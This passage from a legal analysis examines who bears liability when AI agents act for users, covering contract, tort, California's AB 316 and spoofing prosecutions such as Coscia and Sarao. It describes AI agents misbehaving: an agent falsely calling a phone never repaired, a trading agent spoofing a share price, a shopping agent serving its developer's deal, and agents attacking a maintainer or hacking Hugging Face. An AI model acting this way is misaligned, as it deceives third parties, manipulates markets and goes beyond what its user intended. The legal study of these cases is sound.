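Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reply that lawyers should stop trying to discipline software as if it were a person. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and look for engineering solutions. Much of their case rests on APIs, the sets of commands that servers such as Robinhood's accept. If a broker's server has no command for reaching the user's savings account, the agent cannot touch it, however badly it misunderstands its instructions, whereas an employee told to leave the account alone could still use it. Desai and Riedl argue that limiting the available commands in this way can be a stronger control than the threat of a lawsuit.

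Desai and Riedl have a point about money, since a spending limit on a card stops a purchase before it happens, while a court can only deal with it later. But a $500 limit would not stop the shopping agent in their earlier paper, which finds an item at $425 but buys it for $450 because its developer has a deal with the more expensive seller. Heyneman's agent got him into trouble without a payment command, by making a promise in a text message, and a messaging service cannot tell a promise from small talk. Maya's agent also used only permitted commands. Besides controls in APIs, Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user and to build in explanations that let users prevent or reverse mistakes.

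The two sides overlap, because Kolt also wants technical safeguards and Desai and Riedl take their goals from agency law. Better design would prevent some disputes, but when it fails, a court still has to decide whether the user or the third party bears the loss.

### What Tom said to his buyer

The agent wrote "never repaired", but describing the phone was part of the job Tom gave it. A human salesman's description would bind Tom even if the salesman had ignored a private instruction to mention the repair, because the buyer could not have known about the instruction. Under the tool theory, the listing is Tom's own. Either way, the statement counts as his, whether or not he told the agent about the repair.

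In US and English law, a buyer who relied on an important false statement can generally undo the sale, even if the seller believed the statement. Tom would return the $400 and get back a phone worth $250. The buyer may also have statutory rights, especially if Tom is a business seller. If Tom discovers the lie and keeps the money, he can no longer argue that the agent went beyond its authority.

Proving that Tom committed fraud would be harder, because he knew about the repair but not about the statement. In *Armstrong v Strain*, an English case from 1952, the owner of a bungalow knew about its defects, and his estate agent, who did not know the full story, misled the buyers. The Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining the owner's knowledge with the estate agent's words. The result could have been different if the owner had deliberately kept the estate agent in the dark. Tom would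 have the same defence unless he read the listing and left it up, or hid the repair from his agent so that it would write a more favourable one.

Tom can also be bound to a bad price. If his agent accepts $180 for the phone, he has to hand it over. But if a buyer spends an hour manipulating the agent into accepting $5, Tom has a good defense, because that buyer could not reasonably have believed that Tom had agreed.

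## Must the user pay for harm the agent causes to others?

Tom's buyer can return the phone, but the traders who paid $1.06 for Maya's shares have no remedy as easy. They bought through an anonymous market, where a clearing house normally stands between buyer and seller, and Maya told them nothing. To recover their $180 from her, they would need tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. They could argue that she must pay for what the agent did, as an employer pays for what an employee does, or that she was careless herself. The first argument is close to hopeless in England and doubtful in the US. The second is sound in principle, but it works much better for an injury or a libel than for a trading loss.

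### The missing wrongdoer

Vicarious liability normally requires that another person committed a wrong, that this person was the defendant's employee or something close to it, and that the wrong fell within the job. The US Restatement of agency law also covers unpaid helpers whose work the principal has the right to control, so Maya would not escape liability merely because she runs no business.

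Software owes no legal duties, so it cannot breach one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an expert panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, relied on this point in its July 2026 statement on AI harm in English private law. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel concluded that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, which rules out vicarious liability for AI. An employer can still be liable for a human employee who uses AI negligently. Hospitals also owe patients some "non-delegable" duties, as employers do their staff, and remain liable if they hand the task to AI. Maya owes other traders no such duty. The UKJT's statement does not bind judges, but they will probably consider it.

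Maya's case fits the other two requirements fairly well. She has considerable control over her agent because she can redirect or stop it at any time. To decide whether an act was part of the job, US courts often look at whether the employee acted at least partly to serve the employer, and Maya's agent placed its bids to make money for her. If a human assistant had done the same on her behalf, she would probably owe the full $180, however carefully she had chosen him. The argument therefore depends on whether a court requires the wrongdoer to be a human or a company.

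### Contractor, animal, child or borrowed car

The user fares best when the agent is compared to an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a roofer chooses the result but not the methods, and usually owes nothing if the roofer drops a slate on a passer-by. Yao puts a user who types a broad goal in the same position. But software can't be sued as a roofer can, so the victim has nobody to sue unless a court moves the liability elsewhere. Yao moves it to the developer or to whoever deployed the agent. Maya also differs from the homeowner in her control over the work, since she could have dictated every step and chose not to.

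If courts treated the agent like an animal, Maya's liability would depend on what she knew. At common law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does even without fault, but the keeper of a dog is generally liable without fault only if she knew it was dangerous, though many US states have stricter dog-bite statutes. A trading agent would presumably be treated like the dog, so Maya would owe nothing for the first spoof but would be fully liable for any that happened after she found out about it. A victim could reply that published tests had already shown how such agents misbehave. Judges developed these rules for harm such as bites and trampled crops, however, not for lost profits.

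Parents in common-law countries are liable for poor supervision, such as leaving a gun within a child's reach, but not for a child's wrong simply because they are parents. Many US states add some liability for a child's intentional wrongs. Under the supervision rule, Maya would owe money only if she had supervised the agent badly. This leniency is harder to justify for her than for a parent, because she switched the agent on for profit.

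The closest match is probably the rule on borrowed cars. In *Morgans v Launchbury* (1972), the House of Lords held that a woman was not liable for a crash in her car after her husband had taken it to go drinking, because the driver was not on an errand for her. An AI agent is always on an errand for its user, so under this rule Maya would owe the full loss. But this rule too requires a human driver who was at fault, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to other property, such as planes. Unlike Maya, car owners also have to carry insurance.

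Maya owes either nothing or full compensation, depending on which comparison a court uses. Comparisons alone can't settle the question, so the court would have to decide explicitly whether someone who profits from an agent should bear its risks.

### What a careful user would do

A court can judge Maya's own conduct under negligence law, without relying on an analogy. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains that California law makes people responsible for harm caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. The UKJT likewise sees no conceptual obstacle to applying English negligence law to AI. The claimant must show that Maya owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

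A court could examine Maya's open-ended goal and her decision to let the agent act without her approval, as well as her choice of agent, the access she gave it and whether she should have stopped it. Using a well-known model in a separate account would count in her favour, although the separate account protects her savings, not other traders.

US courts sometimes explain negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm, or B < P × L. Suppose Maya's agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of manipulating a price and costing others $180. The expected harm is 18 cents a month. Approving every order might take her an hour, which is a greater burden than 18 cents, so she would not be negligent under the formula if she skipped it.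 She has less excuse for not typing one sentence that forbids orders the agent does not mean to fill, since that takes a few seconds. If the broker then warns her about a suspicious order, the chance of a repeat might rise to one in two. The expected harm would be $90, and she could hardly justify leaving the agent on.

For a developer, 18 cents for each of the 150,000 customers who had agent accounts at Robinhood in September adds up to $27,000 a month, which could pay for a precaution that no single user would bother with. According to Pinsent Masons, the UKJT also expects that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

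The user's supervision matters most when the agent publishes what it writes. In February 2026 a software maintainer, Shambaugh, reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Yao notes that the agent's operator had reportedly let it blog freely and did not review the post. Under the UKJT's test for defamation, a person publishes a statement by participating in its publication or authorising it, and someone who checks the AI's output beforehand is more likely to count as a publisher. This gives users an incentive not to check. A court could reduce that incentive by treating broad permission to blog as authorisation.

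### Does inexperience excuse the user?

The user usually does not have to pay for harm the agent causes to others. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case from 1837, Menlove stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyer argued that he had used his best judgment and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence, rather than measuring care by each person's own abilities.

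*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) was harsher, because the defendant was a learner driver who was trying hard when she hit a lamp post and injured the friend teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, though it halved the damages because the friend shared control of the car. Lord Denning accepted that she was not morally at fault, but put the risk on her because she was insured.

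There are good reasons to apply this rule to Maya. The traders on the other side cannot find out how experienced she is, and they get none of her profit. She could also have easily limited the risk by leaving approval on. But drivers have lessons, a test and compulsory insurance, and everybody knows roughly what competent driving looks like. People have not yet agreed on what competent use of a trading agent looks like, and companies sell the product to people who have never traded.

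*Wells v Cooper* (1958) suggests a fairer comparison. A householder had fitted a door handle that came off in a visitor's hand. The Court of Appeal expected the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job at home, not that of a professional working under contract. By that standard, Maya would have to do what a sensible amateur does, such as reading the warnings, setting limits and reacting to signs of trouble, but she would not have to recognise spoofing in an order book. The UKJT's comments on contributory negligence, which reduces the damages of a claimant who was also careless, support a similar approach. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) picks out two factors from those comments, whether the user is commercial and how far the user checked the output.

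The objective standard seems fair to non-experts if judges compare them with an amateur. If judges compare them with a professional trader, almost any private user who turns approval off would be negligent, and the rule would come close to strict liability.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI that allegedly caused the harm. "Used" has no exception for consumers, so the law covers Maya as well as her agent's developer.

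The statute has a limited effect. While it was still a bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defence, and it noted that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text addresses this concern by preserving other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

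Maya therefore cannot argue that the agent is responsible instead of her. She can still argue that no ordinary user would have expected spoofing, or that the developer should have blocked it. The first of these arguments is hard to distinguish from the one she cannot make, because a claim that nobody could have foreseen the agent's choice sounds much like a claim that it acted on its own.

*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), draws much the same distinction as Lior, treating an agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk rather than as a defence. The paper also treats published incidents as notice of the risk to whoever deploys an agent. That reasoning fits organisations, whose directors have a duty to inform themselves, better than it fits Maya, though she could not ignore a warning on her broker's screen.

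### Judging the agent by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to stop people from escaping liability by delegating to something that has no intentions. Under their proposals, a court could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could instead require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program, even where a human acting alone would be liable only for recklessness or worse. Either way, a person or company pays, and using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

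They reason that the law considers a defendant's state of mind mainly to protect liberty. A US public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, because a stricter rule would frighten people out of speaking. That reason does not apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened.

Ayres and Balkin say less about users than about AI companies. They would hold people who publish a model's output to ordinary defamation law, with a duty to take reasonable steps to check it. That rule suits someone who reads the text before deciding whether to post it, but Tom read nothing and Maya approved nothing. The rule against a lowered duty of care also leaves open which human the agent replaces. If Maya would otherwise have hired an assistant, she pays for everything the agent does, but if she would have hired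 an outside contractor, she usually pays only for her own carelessness.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would go further in some cases. They cite experiments in which agents stuck to goals and formed strategies, and they propose a list of factors for when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They would then attribute that conduct to someone else, without making the AI a legal person, which could expose Maya to liability for a deliberate wrong that no human planned. The reasonable-care version of Ayres and Balkin's proposal seems better suited to private users, because courts would judge them on their own decisions.

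### Yao's reliance on the log

Yao would have courts examine the particular step that caused the harm and classify it by how the human and the agent were working together. There are three categories:

- Tool use means that the human controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary product-liability rules apply if the tool is defective.
- Joint planning covers a user who sets the goal while the agent picks the method. The contractor rule applies, so the user is not automatically liable for the method. (A human who carries out an AI's advice also falls here, under rules borrowed from professional negligence.)
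- Drift means that the agent has replaced the user's goal with another. The user drops out and the developer is strictly liable.

To classify a step, the court would use the log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and intermediate reasoning. It would check whether a human set a goal, whether a chain of sub-goals connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a high-risk action without confirmation.

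Maya's log would show a goal ("make money"), a chain leading from the false bids to the profitable sale, and permission to place orders. The agent did not ask her about the bids, even though they affected other people and had legal consequences. Under Yao's rules, this is joint planning, and attention turns to the developer, who could have required confirmation. Turning approval off counts against Maya, but it does not authorize everything the agent does afterward. If the log instead showed that the agent had placed the bids to help a stranger who had messaged it, the case would be drift and Maya would owe nothing.

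Yao bases the drift rule on the "frolic", in which an employee leaves his work to pursue his own purposes and the employer is not liable for the harm he causes. The comparison is weak because an agent usually has no purposes of its own. The rule also gives the victim nothing unless the developer is liable. For joint planning, Yao says a user who grants broad powers may bear "comparative negligence". That doctrine usually reduces what a careless claimant can recover, so it does not explain when an injured stranger can sue the user.

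The log may be hard to get, because with an outside agent the broker holds the orders but not the conversation. It may also be hard to trust, because the recorded reasoning may be incomplete. Yao admits that the companies most likely to face a claim control the evidence, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete. That rule would help Maya more than it would help someone trying to sue her, because she controls no logs.

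### Helpers and things in Germany and France

German law falls between fault and vicarious liability. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, someone who uses a helper must pay for harm the helper unlawfully causes on the job, unless the user proves that he chose and supervised the helper with care. The section was written for human helpers, though some scholars would apply it to software by analogy. Maya would then bear the burden of proof on whether she took care, which in England would fall on the claimant.

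France has a stricter rule. Under article 1242 of its Civil Code, a person is liable for damage done by things in his keeping, and since a 1930 decision about a lorry, proving that he took care has been no defence. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing. Maya uses and directs the agent, but the developer controls the model inside it. French courts have sometimes split responsibility for a product, holding the maker liable for its internal structure and the user for how it is used. Lawyers also dispute whether software is a "thing". A 2017 government reform draft would have limited the rule to physical objects.

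### The buyer who lost $60

Suppose one trader bought 1,000 of Maya's shares at $1.06 and lost $60 when the price fell back to $1.00. In England he could not hold Maya vicariously liable, so he would sue for negligence. But negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors who cut a factory's power cable had to pay for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit on it, but not for the profit on later batches that the factory could not melt.

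California's Supreme Court ruled similarly in 2019, when it refused to let local businesses recover income lost after a huge gas leak. The exceptions are mostly for people with a special relationship, which two strangers in a market do not have. AB 316 would not help the buyer, since Maya's defence would be that she owed him no duty. The UKJT's statement is little help to him either, because it leaves out the economic torts, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

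Germany's general negligence rule protects listed interests such as health and property, and trading losses are not on the list. France has no such list, so the buyer's chances are better there, but if article 1242 does not cover software, he would still have to prove that Maya was at fault. To recover his $60 in any country, he would have to identify her and show that he would have paid less without the false bids.

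Maya would therefore probably owe nothing in negligence, even if a court thought her careless. Unless the developer or broker is liable, the traders must bear their own losses. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales warned of such gaps, where "no natural or legal person is liable", as quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

Her position would change if she found the 12,000-share bid in her order history, understood it and let the agent carry on. A person who knowingly allows spoofing could be liable for deceit, even if the victim's loss is purely economic.

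## What has happened to people whose trading programs broke the rules?

Even if none of the traders who lost money can recover it from Maya, a regulator could fine her or a prosecutor could charge her. Neither would have to show that she owed anyone a duty of care. Authorities punished people and firms for what their trading programs did long before language models could place orders. In most of those cases, investigators found a written description of what the program was for.

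### The US ban on spoofing

Congress banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The provision, 7 U.S.C. § 6c(a)(5), defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades.

The ban covers trading on "registered entities", which mostly means futures exchanges. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.) Maya's agent traded shares, so the ban does not apply to her. US authorities pursue spoofing in shares under general laws against fraud and manipulation, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. According to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, they must prove intent to cancel in those cases too, and the futures cases are where courts have worked out how to prove it.

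Spoofing requires that the trader already intends to cancel the order when placing it. Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, used this point to separate spoofing from orders that a trader is merely prepared to withdraw. A trader who places a "fill-or-kill" order, for instance, hopes that it will trade, even though it cancels itself unless the market can fill all of it at once. Cancelling an order proves little on its own. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, cancel 98% of their orders.

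Carelessness is not enough to break the ban either. In 2011 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, proposed that the ban should not cover reckless trading, according to its *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). King & Spalding describe the standard in the CFTC's civil cases as intent "beyond recklessness". A criminal prosecutor must prove that intent beyond reasonable doubt, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

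In other ways the offence is broad. The CFTC refused the industry's request to also require an intent to manipulate the market, and in its 2011 proposal it treated a single instance as enough. Prosecutors don't have to show that the price moved. If Maya had placed a large bid on a futures exchange herself, meaning to cancel it, she would have broken the law before any other trader reacted.

### Two traders and their programmers

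Michael Coscia, the defendant in Judge Ripple's case, was the first person a US jury convicted under the ban. In 2011 he commissioned two programs from a programmer, Jeremiah Park. One round of trading in copper futures went like this:

1. The program offered five contracts for sale at slightly more than the market price.
2. It placed much larger buy orders at rising prices just below that offer, so that demand seemed to be surging.
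3. Another trader bought the five contracts.
4. The program then ran the trick in reverse. It showed the market 184 contracts for sale, bought five back one price step lower, and cancelled the large orders.

The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks, and he made $1.4 million. Maya's agent did the same thing, except for the speed and the reverse leg.

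Coscia's defence was that his orders were real because anyone could have traded against them. At times they put as much as $50 million at risk. Prosecutors relied heavily on Park, the program's designer, who testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to work "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market. At Coscia's request, Park had designed the program to cancel a large order if a set time had passed (usually some milliseconds), if someone had filled part of it, or if the small order on the other side had traded in full. The appeal court thought these rules, read together, clearly indicated an intent to cancel.

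The trading records supported Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, while 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders did. Other traders described losses ranging from $480 in 400 milliseconds to probably the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

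When the CFTC asked Coscia why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." This was a poor answer because he had ordered the programming. It would be a much better answer from Maya, who could give it truthfully.

US and UK regulators fined Coscia in 2013. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

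Navinder Sarao is the closest of these defendants to a private user. He traded alone from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport, though on most days he traded futures worth billions of dollars. He started with an off-the-shelf trading platform and paid programmers to customise it. One of his programs kept a block of large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and moved them whenever the market moved. The exchange sends an order to the back of the queue when its size increases, so another program added one contract to Sarao's order whenever other traders lined up behind it. Both programs showed the market a large supply that was very unlikely to trade. Of the 19,888 orders that the first program placed, only 90 traded even in part.

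Navinder Sarao's emails provided most of the evidence against him. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), he told a programmer in 2009 that the software had to work "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed". He later complained of "getting hit on my spoofs all the time". According to Simmons & Simmons' *Navinder Sarao pleads guilty to spoofing and wire fraud*, an English judge in his extradition case called the emails "direct evidence of dishonesty".

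In other emails, Sarao didn't use the word "spoof". He asked for a "cancel if close" function, and wanted the rest of a 500-contract order cancelled as soon as somebody traded two contracts of it. A user who had never heard of spoofing could type the same request to an AI agent in plain English, and prosecutors could interpret it as they did Sarao's.

Sarao's case also shows that spoofing does not need high speed, so an AI agent that takes ten seconds to process each order could still do it. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), Sarao admitted placing five sell orders, worth about $140 million in total, at 9:34 one morning in March 2014 and cancelling them at about 11:00. He had intended to cancel them from the start.

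Sarao could not blame the software, because he switched the programs on and off with a mouse click. He switched on the first one 3,653 times. When the UK regulator asked about the orders that moved with the market, he claimed that he "rarely" placed them.

Prosecutors charged him with 22 counts. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and admitted an unlawful gain of about $12.87 million. Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016) reported that he settled the CFTC's case by accepting a permanent trading ban and more than $38 million in sanctions. About a third of that was forfeited profit, and the rest was a penalty. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, in addition to the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying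 other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

### The developer on trial

Sarao's cooperation included testifying against Jitesh Thakkar, a developer whose small company, Edge Financial Technologies, had built him a custom version of the program that kept his orders at the back of the queue. Coscia's programmer had been a witness, but prosecutors put Thakkar on trial. They charged him with one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar*.

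At Thakkar's 2019 trial, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy because there was no evidence that he and Sarao had an agreement. The jury split ten to two in his favour on the other counts, and the Justice Department dropped the case, as Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) describes.

The CFTC did better in its civil case against the company. Edge settled without admitting or denying the findings in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020). The court found that Edge knew what the function was for. Its employees had exchanged many emails with the customer and watched him demonstrate, in a simulation, how he wanted the orders to behave. They also wrote in a statement of work that "he doesn't want to be hit on the join orders".

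Edge had to pay $72,600, which included the $24,200 it had gained and a penalty, according to Rosen (2020) in *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*. It also could not write trading software for others for two years. The CFTC dropped its claims against Thakkar personally.

A settlement is weaker evidence of what the law requires than a verdict, since Edge may have paid to avoid the cost of a trial. The criminal case is more informative. Prosecutors had a program built for the customer, a written specification and the customer's testimony, yet ten of the twelve jurors wanted to acquit. A similar charge against the developer of Maya's agent would be harder to prove, because nobody at the developer discussed her trades or had heard of her.

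When the Thakkar case ended, the Justice Department had lost two of its three spoofing trials. Perkins Coie attributed the losses to the difficulty of proving an agreement to spoof or specific knowledge of wrongdoing. The department did better between 2020 and 2022, when juries convicted traders from Deutsche Bank, Merrill Lynch and JPMorgan. Those traders had mostly placed their orders by hand, and prosecutors could use their chat messages and the testimony of former colleagues.

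### Cases against firms

Regulators have often charged the firm but not its staff. Athena Capital Research, a New York high-frequency trading firm, exploited the auction that sets closing prices on the Nasdaq exchange. When a share had more buyers than sellers, Athena placed an order to sell in the auction and bought shares on the open market beforehand. Its algorithm, code-named Gravy, made many of those purchases in the last two seconds of the trading day. Those purchases pushed up the closing price, at which Athena then sold its shares.

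For six months in 2009, Athena's trades made up more than 70% of the volume in the affected shares in the seconds before the close. Its staff called this "owning the game" in internal emails. The firm settled for $1 million without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC (2014) announced no charges against any individual.

The Athena case is legally closer to Maya's situation than the futures cases are, because Athena traded shares and the SEC used Rule 10b-5. It also shows that an AI agent can manipulate a price without cancelling any orders. Athena's purchases were genuine, but the firm timed them to move the price.

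The UK's Swift Trade case involved many human traders rather than one program. Swift Trade was a Canadian firm whose traders, in offices around the world, layered orders on the London Stock Exchange in 2007 and 2008. (Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices.) The traders placed bets on share prices with brokers, whose systems automatically sent matching orders to the exchange.

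Swift Trade argued that it had only dealt in the bets. The UK regulator, then called the Financial Services Authority, fined the firm £8 million in 2011, and both a tribunal and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision. So a trader cannot escape liability just because somebody else's software placed the final order. But Swift Trade's traders were relying on that software to copy their orders, while Maya did not know there were any bids. The case also shows the limits of fining a company, since Swift Trade had dissolved before the regulator issued its decision.

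Of the firms in this section, only Knight Capital meant no harm. In July 2012 the US broker was updating the software that sent its customers' orders to market, and a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). That server still had an old function that could no longer detect when an order was complete. On 1 August, 212 small customer orders reached the server, which kept sending orders to the market for 45 minutes. Knight traded 397 million shares by mistake and lost more than $460 million.

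In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Most manipulators disturb the market less than that, but the SEC did not accuse Knight of manipulation. It fined the firm $12 million, mainly because its controls fell short of a rule that applies to brokers. The SEC (2013) noted that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them.

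The SEC did not blame the customers behind the 212 orders either. They had given ordinary instructions, and the fault was in the broker's software. Maya would be in the same position if Robinhood's server had turned her agent's order for 3,000 shares into one for 300,000. Her problem is harder because the agent she chose misbehaved.

### Outwitting somebody else's program

The Norwegian day traders Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby made money from a weakness in another firm's program. In 2007 and 2008 they noticed how an algorithm run by Timber Hill, part of the US group Interactive Brokers, priced rarely traded shares on the Oslo exchange. It raised its price by the same amount after each purchase, however small. Each man, working separately, could push the price up with a few tiny purchases and then sell the algorithm a much larger block.

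An Oslo court convicted them of market manipulation in 2010 and gave them suspended prison sentences. Norway's Supreme Court cleared them in 2012. Their trades were real, and the court did not think they had given the market false or misleading signals, because the algorithm had responded badly to accurate information.

Maya could try to use this defence, since some of the bids raised after her agent bid for 12,000 shares may have come from trading programs. It would probably fail if her agent's bid was never meant to be filled, whereas Larsen and Veiby bought every share they appeared to be buying.

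US prosecutors have also had trouble persuading a jury that fooling a trading bot is a crime. In 2025 they tried two brothers over a $25 million scheme against automated traders on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The defence argued that the brothers had merely used bots to outsmart other traders in a high-risk market. The jury could not agree and the judge declared a mistrial, as reported in IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*. Like Coscia and Sarao, the brothers knew what their software did, and the dispute was over whether it was fraud.

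### No case yet against an AI agent's user

As of early December 2026, no regulator or prosecutor appears to have brought a case against a private user over trades that an AI agent chose. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell noted on LexBlog in July that the CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but they thought it unclear how those precedents apply to a system that places and withdraws orders on its own logic.

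Users aren't necessarily safe just because no case has appeared yet, since Robinhood launched agentic trading only in May 2026 and enforcement is slow. The SEC took five years to settle with Athena, and US authorities charged Sarao about six years after he first emailed a programmer. If an agent like Maya's spoofed a share in the summer of 2026, the public might not hear of a case until the end of the decade.

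Regulators also bring cases against individuals. The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September 2026. Of the 235 that were not follow-ups to earlier cases, two-thirds included charges against at least one individual (SEC, 2026). But with so few cases a year, the agency is unlikely to bring one over a profit of $180. It might take more interest if thousands of accounts running the same agent did the same thing, but it would then have good reason to look at the developer first.

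### What would tie Maya to the 12,000-share bid?

Coscia and Sarao each planned a deception, paid someone to build the program for it, and ran it for profit. Athena's emails show that people there understood what Gravy did. Knight's staff planned no deception, and the SEC did not charge the firm with fraud. Everyone penalized for fraud or spoofing in these cases had either designed the scheme or known about it.

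If investigators looked into Maya's account, they could search for modern equivalents of the evidence in those cases:

| Evidence in earlier cases | Maya's equivalent | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia's and Sarao's instructions to programmers | Her messages to the agent | "Make money" fits any lawful strategy |
| Rules in Coscia's program for cancelling large orders | The agent's recorded reasoning, or any code it wrote | What the bids were for, but not that she knew |
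| Thousands of large orders that almost never traded | Her order history | A pattern, if the agent kept doing it |
| Sarao's mouse clicks | Her approvals, and records of which screens she opened | What she saw and when |
| Sarao's false answer to the UK regulator | Her reply to a question from her broker | Possibly, that she had something to hide |

The agent's reasoning log could be the most striking evidence if it contains a line such as "place large bids to lift the price, then cancel". That would be clearer than anything Coscia told Park, but no human would have written it. Judge Ripple described the ban as covering only people who themselves had the specific intent to cancel when the order was placed. On that reading, a spoofing charge against Maya should fail unless a court accepts a theory like Gervais and Nay's and treats the agent's apparent intention as hers.

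The order history is weak evidence against Maya on its own. Statistics helped convict Coscia because they covered tens of thousands of orders and matched a design he had asked for. One cancelled bid proves almost nothing, and while two hundred would prove that the agent had a method, prosecutors would still need evidence connecting Maya to that method.

That could be a single message. If she opened her order history, saw that the agent had cancelled the large bid after the sale and typed "do that again", she would have given an instruction much like Sarao's. Her intent would count from then on, even though the software came up with the idea. If she looked at the page and left the agent running without saying anything, her intent would be harder to judge, because a jury would have to decide whether an amateur understood what she was seeing.

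Choosing not to look is also risky, because US courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the person believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Never checking the order history would not meet that test, but a user might meet it if she told her agent "use whatever works and don't tell me how" after a friend had warned her that such agents fake their bids.

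Her broker's terms matter less than they seem to. Robinhood's customers accept all risk for trades their agents make, and the lawyers on LexBlog read this as suggesting that users are responsible even for criminal violations. A contract can determine whether Maya or the broker bears a loss, but it does not change the fact that she lacked intent.

If the broker or a regulator asks about the bids, her safest answer is that she did not know about them. An invented explanation, such as a plan to build a larger stake, would present the agent's trade as her own strategy, and the chat log would contain no mention of such a plan from her.

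## Who commits market abuse when no person intended the trade?

If Maya knew nothing about the 12,000-share bid, she has a good defense to a charge of spoofing. But the bid still misled the traders who paid $1.06, so the price was manipulated even though nobody meant to manipulate it.

Joseph Hall, a partner at the US law firm Davis Polk, argues in "The vanishing defendant" that the law depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". That is difficult when software pursues a goal for long periods without human direction. The article is part of the firm's series *Agentic AI and securities law*, published in mid-2026. The next article in the series covers manipulation, a doctrine Hall describes as "built around an actor whose intent is to mislead the market".

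Outside the markets, OpenAI's agents have already hacked the AI company Hugging Face without a human telling them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks how regulators would respond to such an incident in the securities markets, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person was behind the crime.

US law has several rules that could make someone liable when no person intended the trade, but Congress and the courts developed most of them for firms and their staff, and they fit a private user badly.

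### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Most federal appeals courts accept recklessness as scienter under Rule 10b-5, but they define it narrowly. Under a much-quoted test from *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), a reckless person departs drastically from ordinary care and creates a danger of misleading buyers or sellers. The danger must be either known to the person or so obvious that they must have been aware of it.

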